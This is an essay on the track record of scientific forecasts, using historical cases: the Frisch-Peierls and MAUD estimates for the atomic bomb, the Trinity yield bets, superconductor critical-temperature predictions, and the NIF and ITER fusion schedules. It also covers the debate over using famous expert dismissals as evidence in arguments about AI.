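| | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | MAUD Committee, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
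| Possible? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical mass of uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg | About 10 kg | About 46 kg |
| Energy, in tons of TNT or dynamite | 1,000 | 1,800 | 18,600 to 21,000 (first test, with plutonium) |
| Date | Several months to separate the uranium, at best | Material by the end of 1943 | First test in July 1945 |
| Cost | Not prohibitive | About £5 million for the plant | Many times higher |

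(The committee's critical mass comes from Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*.)

Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of more than seventy. Reed traces the whole error to their overestimate of one constant, the fission cross-section, which measures how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. They had at least told the government to look for an error there. Since the mass of a ball grows with the cube of its radius, a factor of seventy-seven in mass is only a little over four in radius, but somebody had to produce the full mass. The error may even have helped the project, since a pound of uranium-235 sounds much easier to obtain in wartime than a hundred pounds, though there is no way to test this.

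The estimate of 1,000 tons was also low, but this mattered much less. Reed notes that a typical bomb of the time weighed 500 pounds, so even 1,000 tons was about four thousand times as much. A government deciding whether to start work did not need to know whether the true figure was eighty thousand times.

The committee's date would have failed the test that Fye and colleagues applied to technology forecasts. The committee was forecasting about 29 months ahead, from July 1941 to the end of 1943, so the test would allow an error of about nine months. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, about nineteen months after the predicted date, and the bomb's material cannot have been ready long before then.

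### The betting pool at Trinity

By the summer of 1945, after two years of theory and measurement, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory were about to test a plutonium bomb at a site called Trinity. They still disagreed widely about its yield, the energy it would release, and scientists at the laboratory ran a betting pool on it. As late as 10 July, six days before the test, the official most probable value was only 4,000 tons of TNT, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*.

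| Estimate before the test | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the laboratory | 200 or 300 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of its explosives division | About 1,000 |
| Official most probable value | 4,000 |
| James Conant, a visiting science administrator | 4,400 |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 |
| Isidor Rabi | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller | About 45,000 |

(Accounts differ on Oppenheimer's bet. Atomic Archive gives 200 tons, while Science Musings (1992), which follows a history by Richard Rhodes and also supplies Bethe's figure, gives 300.)

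Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that the official yield, declared in 1945, was 18,600 tons. *The Trinity Test* gives a later calculation of 21,000 tons. Rabi's guess was very close, while the official estimate before the test was too low by a factor of about five. Most of the other guesses were also too low. Conant records in *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* that a few pessimists chose zero, though everyone he spoke to the night before felt confident that the bomb would explode. Kistiakowsky, a chemist, recalls in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had no confidence at all in the physicists' yield calculations. The physicists eagerly bet against him and were right to do so.

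The yield was harder to calculate than whether an explosion was possible, because a bomb blows itself apart before all of its material has reacted. Physicists knew well how much energy each fission releases, but they were much less sure how many fissions would occur before that happened, and they could not find out without setting off a bomb. The test's planners seem to have recognized this uncertainty, since their safety arrangements allowed for a yield of up to 20,000 tons of TNT.

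More experience did not remove the problem. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was far larger than its designers had calculated because they had left out one nuclear reaction. The theory was sound, but the designers' list of what would happen was incomplete, as with the F-1's pressure swings.

### The Wrights' wind tunnel

The Wright brothers had much less theory to work with, because no theory of the time could predict how much lift a given wing would produce. In 1901, the year of Wilbur's fifty-year forecast, their glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured the forces on model wings of many shapes, and used the results to design the glider of 1902 and the powered aeroplane of 1903.

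The Wrights could learn from small models because a model wing in a wind tunnel behaves enough like a full-sized one to be useful. The MAUD Committee, by contrast, warned that a bomb's "main principle cannot be tested on a small scale". Below the critical mass there is no small explosion to measure, so nobody could have built a series of gradually better bombs and extended the trend. Anyone extrapolating in 1940 from the power of ordinary explosives would have missed the atomic bomb, which could be forecast only by calculation.

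### The dispute over the anecdotes

People arguing about AI now regularly cite Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright. The philosopher Toby Ord uses all three in *The Precipice* as evidence that eminent scientists' confident dismissals of a technology are not reliable enough to bet our lives on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already used them to argue that no clear warning will precede advanced AI. Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agrees with much of what they conclude but thinks the three stories support it less well than the two men suggest. Several readers disagreed with him in the comments.

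Ord writes that Szilard conceived the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech, though he acknowledges in a footnote that there is some debate about the timing. Aird objected that the speech had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, so the timing was no coincidence and Rutherford's error was less surprising. A commenter replied that this made things worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery, and if expert dismissals regularly backfired like this, they would be more dangerous than Ord claims. Aird largely conceded this point.

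Rutherford may not have meant what he said in his speech. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford saw the prospect of a terrible weapon and deliberately played it down. Badash and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that in 1916 Rutherford hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. But they also quote a private letter, apparently from around 1919, in which he told an old friend not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had little reason to pretend in such a letter. It was written long before the speech, so it doesn't refute Jenkin, but it makes sincere doubt look like the simpler explanation.

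Even if Rutherford was sincere, he may have made a narrower claim than people remember. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, omits the words that limited his claim to present means and present knowledge, as do most retellings. But Szilard's *Reminiscences* includes an editorial quotation from a 1939 biography in which Rutherford wrongly predicts that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

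Aird argues that Fermi's 10% may have been a good forecast, and that judging Fermi's calibration would take many more of his predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. One commenter answered that a forecast that leaves listeners with the wrong impression is, in practice, about as bad as a wrong one. If experts habitually call a 10% chance "remote", nobody can learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird replied that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did, and this seems the most useful lesson of the episode.

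If Anyone Builds It asks what physical argument lay behind "Nuts!". One defence is that the Earth would already have exploded if such reactions were possible, which the book dismisses as invented after the fact. Rutherford had used much the same argument in his letter, about twenty years before Fermi's remark. It was still a bad argument, because engineers can arrange materials in ways that nature has not. A better defence of Fermi is that Szilard had searched for years and had given up only weeks earlier. But fission had since given Szilard a specific reason to expect spare neutrons, and there is no sign in the story that Fermi had a specific reason to doubt it.

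The Wright story is the weakest evidence of the three. It rests on a speech Wilbur gave seven years later, and Aird suggests that Wilbur may have embellished the story, misremembered it or been venting frustration after a bad season. A commenter rightly pointed out that Aird had no evidence for any of these explanations. Still, the fifty-year prediction was at most a private remark between brothers, which is a poor guide to the forecasts that experts make in public.

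Aird's more serious objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably started with a point to make and picked cases that supported it. Someone searching the whole history of technology for embarrassing predictions would find a few whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them is almost no evidence of which rate is closer to the truth. One reader compared the cases to weighing a single sweet from a bag, which tells you a lot if you had no idea what sweets weigh. Aird answered that this works only if you draw the sweet at random.

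Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped compile a list of sudden technological jumps, had a better reply. He argued that if there have been only about a hundred really important technologies, and both nuclear weapons and aeroplanes took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies do so, however anyone found the examples. Aird accepted this for the most important technologies, which are the ones Ord and Yudkowsky care about. A minimum of 2% is enough to show that experts can't rule such surprises out, but the true rate could still be 2% or 60%. The graded lists of forecasts, in which technologies arrived early roughly as often as late, are better evidence of the true rate.

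## Superconductors: one field with and without a predictive theory

Physicists could derive the atomic bomb because their theory covered the relevant materials. Superconductors are a more mixed case, because a theory from 1957 lets physicists calculate how some of them will behave before anyone makes them but helps little with others. Both kinds come from the same field and decades, so comparing them is a fairly good way to see what a theory adds to a forecast.

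### How to calculate a critical temperature

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below its critical temperature, *T*c. The first known example was mercury, in 1911, with a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* explains that a superconductor that worked at room temperature, around 295 K, could carry electricity without losses and make MRI scanners much simpler.

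In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductivity arises in ordinary metals. Electrons repel each other, but an electron moving through a metal also pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly inwards. The atoms are heavy and spring back slowly, so for a moment they leave a patch of extra positive charge, which attracts a second electron. Below the critical temperature this attraction binds electrons into pairs, which move through the metal without resistance. Physicists call the atoms' vibrations phonons, and they call materials that superconduct this way conventional superconductors.

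Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer treated the attraction as a single constant, which was too crude for calculating the critical temperature of a particular metal. In 1968 William McMillan published a more practical formula, based on numerical solutions of a more detailed version of the theory:

*T*c = (Θ / 1.45) × exp( −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ∗ (1 + 0.62 λ)) )

Θ is the Debye temperature, a measure of how fast the atoms can vibrate. λ is the strength of the attraction through phonons, and μ∗ is the effective strength of the direct repulsion between electrons.

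McMillan derived λ from measured critical temperatures, so putting his values into the formula would only return those temperatures. In *Electron-phonon interactions and related physical properties of metals from linear-response theory*, Savrasov and Savrasov instead calculated λ from the behaviour of a metal's electrons and atoms, and got 0.44 for aluminium. With aluminium's Debye temperature of about 428 K and a typical μ∗ of 0.13, the exponent is −1.04 × 1.44 / (0.44 − 0.13 × 1.27), or about −5.45, and the formula gives 295 × 0.0043 ≈ 1.3 K. The measured value is 1.18 K.

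The method is less accurate than this example suggests. Savrasov and Savrasov put their accuracy at about 10%, and because λ is inside an exponential, a 10% error in λ could move the answer for aluminium to anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 K. The repulsion, μ∗, is also uncertain. *Enhanced Coulomb pseudopotentials in high-pressure hydrides from first principles* (Bozier and Pickard, 2026) explains that most researchers assume a μ∗ between 0.1 and 0.15, mainly because such values reproduce the known critical temperatures of the elements. That range alone gives answers for aluminium from 0.7 to 2.5 K. For niobium, with a calculated λ of 1.26, the formula gives about 19 K, twice the measured 9.25 K.

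The calculation is mostly a derivation, but one of its constants comes from the kind of measurement it is supposed to predict. It was good enough to show that aluminium would have to be extremely cold to superconduct, but not to predict the temperature much more precisely.

### The supposed ceiling

Many physicists also thought the theory limited how high a critical temperature could go. Stronger coupling between electrons and phonons raises *T*c, but it also makes the atoms vibrate more slowly, which lowers *T*c. Within one family of materials, the coupling strength λ is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the vibration frequency. Ignoring the repulsion between electrons, McMillan's formula then makes *T*c proportional to exp(−1/λ)/√λ, which peaks at a λ of about 2. McMillan put the highest possible critical temperature at 30 to 40 K, according to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*.

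In 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued for a limit on different grounds. In a simplified model of a metal, the attraction could not exceed the direct repulsion without making the metal unstable, which limited *T*c to about 10 K. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir of the Soviet physicist, recalls that many people thought a complete theory of superconductivity ought to predict a "sensible" limit of around 30 K. By 1986 the common belief was that the phonon mechanism could not raise *T*c above 30 to 40 K, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025).

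The ceiling had lost much of its theoretical support by then. In *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* (1975), Allen and Dynes found McMillan's formula highly accurate for known materials with λ below 1.5 but wrong for large values, and called the limit at λ = 2 "spurious". In the full theory, *T*c keeps rising with the square root of λ, so the vibration frequency does not cap it. Ginzburg and his associates had also criticized Cohen and Anderson's argument. Cohen eventually accepted the criticism, but Anderson held to the limit for the rest of his life.

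McMillan's ceiling was partly an extrapolation, although it looked like a derivation. He applied a formula outside the range where it worked and assumed that future superconductors would resemble the metals he had studied. The experts of 1986 were therefore overconfident even about materials their theory covered.

### Copper oxides

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Karl Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide. They found it by making and testing compounds, guided by chemical intuition, because they had no theory for calculating which compound would work. Other groups soon found related materials with much higher critical temperatures, including one at 93 K, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Physics World gives the range of critical temperatures for copper oxides as 30 to 133 K.

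The ceiling applied only to superconductors that work through phonons, and most physicists think something else binds the electrons in copper oxides. One could defend the ceiling on those grounds, but that wouldn't help a laboratory that had decided in 1985 not to look for a superconductor above 40 K. Rutherford's "moonshine" can be defended in a similar way, because it was also a narrower claim than the one people heard.

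Physicists still don't agree on a theory that would let them calculate the critical temperature of a new copper oxide. They can extrapolate from past discoveries, but that could have misled them badly. The highest critical temperature at normal pressure rose from about 30 K in 1986 to 133 K in 1993, or roughly 15 K a year. Extending that trend would have predicted a room-temperature superconductor by about 2004. Instead, the 1993 record stood for more than thirty years.

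*Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) reports that researchers broke the record in 2026. Charter97 (2026), a Russian-language news site, gives the new figure as 151 K. The team squeezed the previous record-holding material to nearly 30 gigapascals (GPa), about 300,000 atmospheres, then quickly released the pressure while the sample was cold, which preserved part of the temperature gain from compression.

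Iron-based superconductors, like the copper oxides, were a surprise. In 2008 researchers raised the critical temperature of this new family from 26 K to 43 K by swapping elements, and soon afterwards to 56 K. *What will be the maximum Tc in the iron-based superconductors?* (2008) notes that the increase passed 39 K, "the commonly assumed McMillan Limit", and compares the excitement to that of 1986.

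### Hydrides

The corrected theory also suggested where to find higher critical temperatures among conventional superconductors. Light atoms vibrate faster, which favours a high *T*c, and hydrogen is the lightest atom. Physicists had long proposed that highly compressed hydrogen would superconduct at high temperatures, but making it metallic has proved extremely difficult. Hydrogen-rich compounds, called hydrides, need less pressure.

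*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) says that progress was slow for decades because nobody knew which hydrides to try. This changed when researchers developed programs that search for the stable arrangement of atoms in a compound at a given pressure. Once they have a likely structure, they can calculate how its atoms vibrate, how strongly the vibrations couple to the electrons, and then the critical temperature. They can do this before anyone has made the compound.

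| Hydride | Predicted *T*c and pressure | Measured *T*c and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| H₃S (hydrogen and sulphur) | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at 150 GPa (2015) |
| LaH₁₀ (lanthanum and hydrogen) | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250–260 K at about 180–190 GPa (2018–2019) |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ (lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen) | 296 K at 250 GPa (2024) | Up to 298 K at 260 GPa (2025), not yet replicated |

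(The forecasts in the first two rows come from Duan and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues.)

The forecast for LaH₁₀ was only about 5% to 14% too high, at a temperature more than six times the supposed ceiling. The hydride forecasts were also more accurate than the calculation for niobium. McMillan's formula suggests one reason, which is that errors in λ matter less when coupling is strong. A 10% error in λ can change *T*c by a factor of nearly two when λ is small, as in aluminium, but by only about 7% when λ is about 2, which is typical of these hydrides.

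The match for H₃S was still closer than the method's accuracy justified. Bozier and Pickard show that treating the atoms' vibrations more realistically lowers the calculated *T*c by around 70 K. Calculating the repulsion, instead of assuming a μ∗ of 0.1, lowers it by 35 to 50 K if the simpler treatment of the vibrations is kept. They note that many researchers use a μ∗ of 0.16 for H₃S because it best fits the measurements, which is reasonable for explaining a result but doesn't help forecast one. Their most complete calculation is 10 to 20 K below the measured value.

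### The room-temperature claim

The result in the last row of the table would be the most impressive success if it holds up. Yanming Ma's group predicted that LaSc₂H₂₄ could superconduct at up to 316 K, then made a compound that seemed to match. Song and colleagues report that its electrical resistance fell to zero in some samples, that magnetic fields lowered its critical temperature, as expected for a superconductor, and that X-ray measurements agreed with the predicted structure.

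However, the researchers could not show that the material expels magnetic fields, another standard test of superconductivity, because the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across. X-rays also reveal little about where the hydrogen atoms are. Sven Friedemann, a physicist at the University of Bristol who was not involved, told Physics World that the results strongly suggested superconductivity but left some doubt about whether LaSc₂H₂₄ was responsible.

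Another group, Semenok, Troyan and colleagues (2026), tried to reproduce the result in *Stability Analysis of Superconductivity in P6/mmm-LaSc2H24 and its Experimental Reproducibility*. They started from an alloy of lanthanum and scandium, compressed it to 250–280 GPa, and found no trace of superconductivity between 245 and 300 K. Yet their own calculation agreed with the prediction, giving a transition temperature above 300 K at 300 GPa. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since Semenok, Zhou and Struzhkin (2024) had already studied lanthanum-scandium hydrides at up to 220 GPa. The 2026 group suspects that the original group succeeded because it deposited the two metals together as a film.

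This explanation is plausible but unproven. So far, only the group that made the forecast supports the measurement. *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Hydride Materials at High Pressures* (2026), a German Physical Society (DPG) session programme, describes hydride records as confirmed only up to 250 K.

Even if the forecast of the critical temperature is right, the theory did not tell the researchers how to make the material, and they had to work that out by trial and error. They had calculated that it would be stable at pressures as low as 167 GPa, but their first attempts, below 200 GPa, failed to produce it, as did about ten more between 200 and 250 GPa. Guangtao Liu, one of the team, told Physics World that most of the experiments failed and that they damaged at least 70 pairs of the diamonds used to squeeze the samples.

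### What the successes leave out

The table lists only hydrides that researchers believe they have made, so it can't show how often such predictions succeed. Like a list of famous failed forecasts, it is a biased sample, but it favors successes. For many predicted hydrides, no one has been able to measure *T*c.

*The Search for Superconductivity in High Pressure Hydrides* (2018), for example, reports a prediction of 303 K for YH₁₀, a compound of yttrium and hydrogen, at 400 GPa. Song and colleagues list two other yttrium hydrides, but not YH₁₀, among the superconductors discovered since. They also mention a forecast of 351 to 473 K, a range that includes the boiling point of water, for a still-unmade high-pressure compound of lithium, magnesium and hydrogen. *High-throughput discovery of robust room-temperature superconductors among complex ternary clathrate hydrides* (2024) adds further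 candidates above 300 K. The predicted *T*c of an unmade compound may still be right, but a forecast that the compound would provide a working superconductor has so far failed.

The delay between prediction and confirmation also varies widely. Experimenters confirmed H₃S within about a year but took a decade to confirm CaH₆, a calcium hydride predicted in 2012. An investor could not have used the calculated critical temperatures to tell which one to expect first.

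Forecasts also become less reliable for some of the most attractive candidates. Two groups predicted that Mg₂IrH₆, a hydride of magnesium and iridium, would superconduct at normal pressure, but one calculated a *T*c of 160 K and the other 71 K. Nobody has made the compound, so neither figure has been tested. Bozier and Pickard traced most of the gap to two shortcuts in the higher forecast. It used a constant number of available electron states across energies, although that number peaks sharply in Mg₂IrH₆, and a μ∗ of 0.16, whereas Bozier and Pickard calculated about 0.39. Each correction lowered *T*c by around 40 K.

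They point out that a large number of available electron states tends to strengthen both the attraction and the repulsion. The usual μ∗ is therefore least reliable for many of the materials that look best. A researcher who screens thousands of compounds and picks those with the highest predicted *T*c will tend to include some whose *T*c is overestimated.

Even with a theory, researchers can miss a superconductor because nobody thinks to apply the theory to it. Chemists had known magnesium diboride for decades before researchers discovered in 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K. It is a conventional superconductor, so the 1957 theory already covered it. Missing it is harder to excuse than missing a hydride, because it superconducts without extreme pressure.

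Measurements can be wrong as well. Nature published claims of superconductivity at or near room temperature in 2020 and 2023, both for hydrides, and *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026) lists both papers as retracted. A forecast of a room-temperature superconductor by 2020 would have looked correct until the first paper was retracted. This is another reason to wait for replication before counting the LaSc₂H₂₄ forecast as fully successful.

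The reliability of a forecast about superconductors therefore depends heavily on the question. Given a conventional superconductor's structure, physicists can often calculate its critical temperature to within a few tens of per cent, though they can be off by a factor of two, as with niobium and Mg₂IrH₆. They have no comparable calculation for a new copper oxide. Even a perfect theory of conventional superconductors would not be enough to predict the highest critical temperature that any material will reach by 2050, because it could not rule out a material that superconducts by another mechanism.

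## Fusion energy: good theory and missed forecasts

In some ways, physicists understand fusion better than they understand superconductors. They measured decades ago how readily hydrogen nuclei fuse at different temperatures, and they know the equations that govern the hot gas in which they fuse. Even so, physicists have overestimated the output of a fusion experiment by a factor of hundreds, and the people planning fusion machines have missed their target dates by decades.

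### Fusion gain

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron, and release energy. Because the nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to be at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei.

Fusion gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain above 1 can still mean a net loss of energy, because the ratio leaves out losses in the equipment. The laser at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California draws about 300 megajoules (MJ) from the grid to deliver about 2 MJ.

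The helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, and they can heat the remaining fuel before they escape. If they heat it faster than it cools, fusion speeds up by itself. In the 1950s the engineer John Lawson derived the conditions for this, which depend on the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it keeps its heat. Laser fusion compresses the fuel to many times the density of lead for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Magnetic fusion uses a plasma far thinner than air and is designed to keep its heat in for seconds. Lawson's derivation still holds, but it doesn't predict whether a particular machine will reach the conditions.

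### The National Ignition Campaign

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a small fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside. NIF's goal was ignition, which its scientists now define as a gain above 1.

The designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, had detailed simulation codes and were confident in their designs. *Update on specifications for NIF ignition targets* (Haan, Amendt and colleagues, 2006) added up the expected imperfections in several designs that used 1 MJ of laser energy and found an adequate margin for ignition in all of them. Lindl (2008), the chief scientist of the NIF programmes, presented a design that he considered robust enough to release more than 1 MJ. The first attempt was due in 2010.

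Outsiders were more cautious. In *NIF Ignition* (2005), Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues reviewed the plans on behalf of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They called success in the first attempts "possible" but "unlikely", according to *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion*. In 2010 the GAO, the US government's auditor, reported that independent experts still thought ignition at the first attempt was unlikely.

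*Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix* reports that none of the nearly three dozen shots with frozen fuel had ignited by the time the National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the views of outside reviewers a few months before the end. The best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that the helium nuclei would heat the fuel substantially. Instead, the pressure in the fuel was only a third to a half of what ignition required. The reviewers were most concerned that the codes had become a poor guide to which experiment to try next.

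The codes still overpredicted yields after researchers adjusted them to fit the early part of an implosion. *A high-resolution integrated model of the National Ignition Campaign cryogenic layered experiments* describes simulations that researchers had tuned to match the measured speed and timing of shots from June 2011. The measured yields were only 15% to 40% of the calculated ones.

Crandall describes several causes. Less energy reached the capsule than the codes predicted, and modellers had to apply a correction of up to 60% to match the measurements. Better data on the capsule's material later reduced the correction to about 20%. The capsule's shell was supposed to move inwards at 370 kilometres a second, but above 300 its material started mixing into the fuel and the yield dropped. The fuel also seemed to be compressed unevenly.

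Small flaws like these can combine into a huge error. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce an analysis of one shot from March 2012. The researchers simulated a perfect implosion, then added the flaws separately and together:

| Simulation | Neutrons released (trillions) |
|---|---|
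| Perfect implosion | 33,000 |
| With uneven X-rays only | 3,900 |
| With the membrane that holds the capsule only | 2,200 |
| With all the flaws, in two dimensions | 1,100 |
| With all the flaws, in three dimensions | 600 |
| Measured result | 420 |

The perfect implosion would have released almost eighty times as many neutrons as the real one. Each neutron comes from one fusion reaction, so the neutron count implies that the real implosion released only about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy. Lindl had forecast more than 1,000 kilojoules, though for a capsule made of a different material.

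The membrane is thinner than a soap bubble, and known physics was enough to explain the damage it did. But the last simulation in the table explains the failed shots rather than forecasting them, because the researchers chose which flaws to include after seeing the results. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that adding effects identified since the campaign brought the simulations much closer to the measurements. This was progress, but it left open whether the list of flaws was complete.

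### Too much pessimism after the failure

After the campaign, forecasts of ignition became more pessimistic. In 2012 several of Crandall's reviewers were still optimistic about ignition within a few years. By 2014 researchers had switched to gentler implosions, which behaved more like the simulations. But Edwards (2014) put the best yield at only about 27 kilojoules and said ignition would require stronger compression. According to *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* in Physics Today, a 2016 US government report said the question was "if" NIF could ignite in its current form, not when. Stephen Bodner, a critic of the project, told the magazine that the report confirmed what he had predicted in 1995.

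Estimates of how much laser energy ignition needed also rose. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (July 2022) notes that physicists had once put it at 1 MJ but now put it at about 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model. On 5 December 2022, NIF released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy. The 1 MJ estimate was too low for the designs of its time, and the later estimates were too high by a factor of at least two.

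### The forecast for December 2022

In August 2021 a NIF shot released 1.35 MJ, a gain of 0.7. The laboratory then repeated the shot several times with the same design, and the yield varied a great deal. The repeats were disappointing, but they were very useful for forecasting because they showed how large this variation could be.

Kustowski and colleagues explain how their team used them:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with different combinations of flaws, such as uneven X-rays, mixing and bad timing.
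2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulations. The next step needed about a million runs, far too many for the full code.
3. For each real shot, they worked out which combinations of flaws would produce the measurements.
4. They combined the shots into one estimate of how large the flaws tend to be and how they vary together.
5. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to match, and calculated the range of yields that the same flaws would produce.

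The new design had a thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy. The team gave it a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. They showed this forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. They projected a yield two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot produced 2.3 times that record.

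The forecast made a week before the shot was around 50%, according to *Predicting fusion ignition*, Imperial College London's summary of a talk on the work. Many accounts give it as 74%, the figure in a paper that Brian Spears and colleagues published in Science in 2025, but this seems to come from a later version of the model. Kelli Humbird, one of the team, told Gizmodo, in *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, that later changes to the model's physics had raised its predictions from 50% to 70%. The team had already seen the result when they made the changes, so the 74% is closer to a backtest than to a forecast.

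A forecast of 74% would have a Brier score of 0.07, while 50.2% scores 0.25, the same as a coin toss. The original forecast was more useful than its score suggests, because no earlier shot had ignited, and someone who relied on that record and said 5% would have scored 0.90. Humbird said that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues say later shots with the new design also matched the predictions, but they are assessing their own method.

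Adding past shots to the simulations helped because the simulations could show what a given flaw would do to a new design, but not how large the flaws would be in practice. The past shots showed how large they had been, though simulations were still needed to work out how a thicker capsule would respond to them. Humbird described the result to Gizmodo as "a distribution of things that go wrong".

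This works only if the new design has roughly the same flaws as the old one. That was a reasonable assumption in 2022, when the team was forecasting a modest change to a design that had already reached a gain of 0.7. In 2008, the designers had no similar shots to learn from.

### ITER and the confinement formula

Most magnetic fusion research uses tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. The largest, ITER, is under construction in southern France. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. No magnetic machine had reached a gain of 1 by early 2026.

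ITER's gain depends on its confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. Most of the heat leaks out through turbulence, a mass of small swirls in the plasma. When physicists were designing ITER in the 1990s, they knew the equations for turbulence but could not solve them well enough to predict the leak. So they collected measurements from earlier tokamaks and fitted a power law to them, in which each quantity is raised to a fixed exponent. The standard version, from 1998, is:

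τ = 0.0562 × *I*^0.93 × *B*^0.15 × *n*^0.41 × *P*^−0.69 × *R*^1.97 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58 × *M*^0.19

Here τ is the confinement time (in seconds), *I* is the electric current in the plasma (in millions of amperes), *B* is the magnetic field (in tesla), *n* is the density (in units of 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre) and *P* is the rate at which the plasma loses heat (in megawatts). *R* is the distance from the centre of the doughnut's hole to the middle of the plasma (in metres). The other symbols describe the plasma's shape and the average mass of its nuclei.

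The exponent of 1.97 on *R* is the main reason ITER is so big. Doubling the radius with everything else the same makes the confinement time almost four times as long. The exponent of −0.69 on *P* means that doubling the heating power shortens the confinement time by 38%, so the plasma holds only about 24% more heat.

For ITER, the formula gives about 3.6 seconds. This is a trend extrapolation, much like the scaling laws for neural networks. The largest tokamaks used in the fit, such as JET in England, had a radius of around 3 metres. ITER's radius is 6.2 metres, and its plasma has about ten times the volume of JET's. The formula also combines data from machines that differ in many ways besides size, so it is hard to be sure that size alone causes the improvement.

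A formula that predicts confinement time quite well could still predict the gain badly, because even a small error in confinement time could have a large effect on the gain. At a gain of 10, the helium nuclei would supply 100 MW of heat and the external heaters 50 MW, so the plasma would be losing 150 MW. If confinement turned out 10% worse than the formula predicts, keeping the plasma at the same temperature and density would take about 211 MW, since the extra heating also worsens confinement. The external heaters would have to supply 111 MW, reducing the gain to about 4.5. If confinement were 10% better, the heaters would need to supply only about 10 MW, and the gain would be almost 50. This is a simplified calculation, and ITER's operators could change other settings to compensate.

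In 2021 Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues refitted the power law to a larger set of measurements, including some from machines with metal inner walls like ITER's. In the version they studied most closely, confinement time rises only slightly faster than in proportion to the radius, whereas in the 1998 formula it rises almost with the square of the radius. The newer version predicts a somewhat shorter confinement time for ITER. Both fit the existing machines reasonably well, and we can't tell from the measurements which will hold in a machine twice as large. Computer simulations of turbulence have improved a great deal since the 1990s and offer a partial check, but nobody will know how large the error is until ITER runs.

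### Dates and funding

ITER's performance forecast can't be tested until the machine is finished, but its schedule has already failed several times. When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected it to start operating in 2016. They moved the date to 2019 in 2010, to 2025 in 2016, and to 2034 in 2024. The planned start was therefore still ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the 2034 plan starts with a more complete machine than the earlier plans did. The 2024 revision delayed the use of deuterium and tritium, which ITER needs to reach its target gain, by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

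These delays came mainly from manufacturing problems that even a perfect theory of plasma turbulence would not have predicted. The partners had to build parts that nobody had made before, in factories on three continents, and some arrived with defects that took years to repair. NIF had the opposite problem. Its laser worked very well by 2012, but the fuel capsules did not behave as researchers had forecast from simulations.

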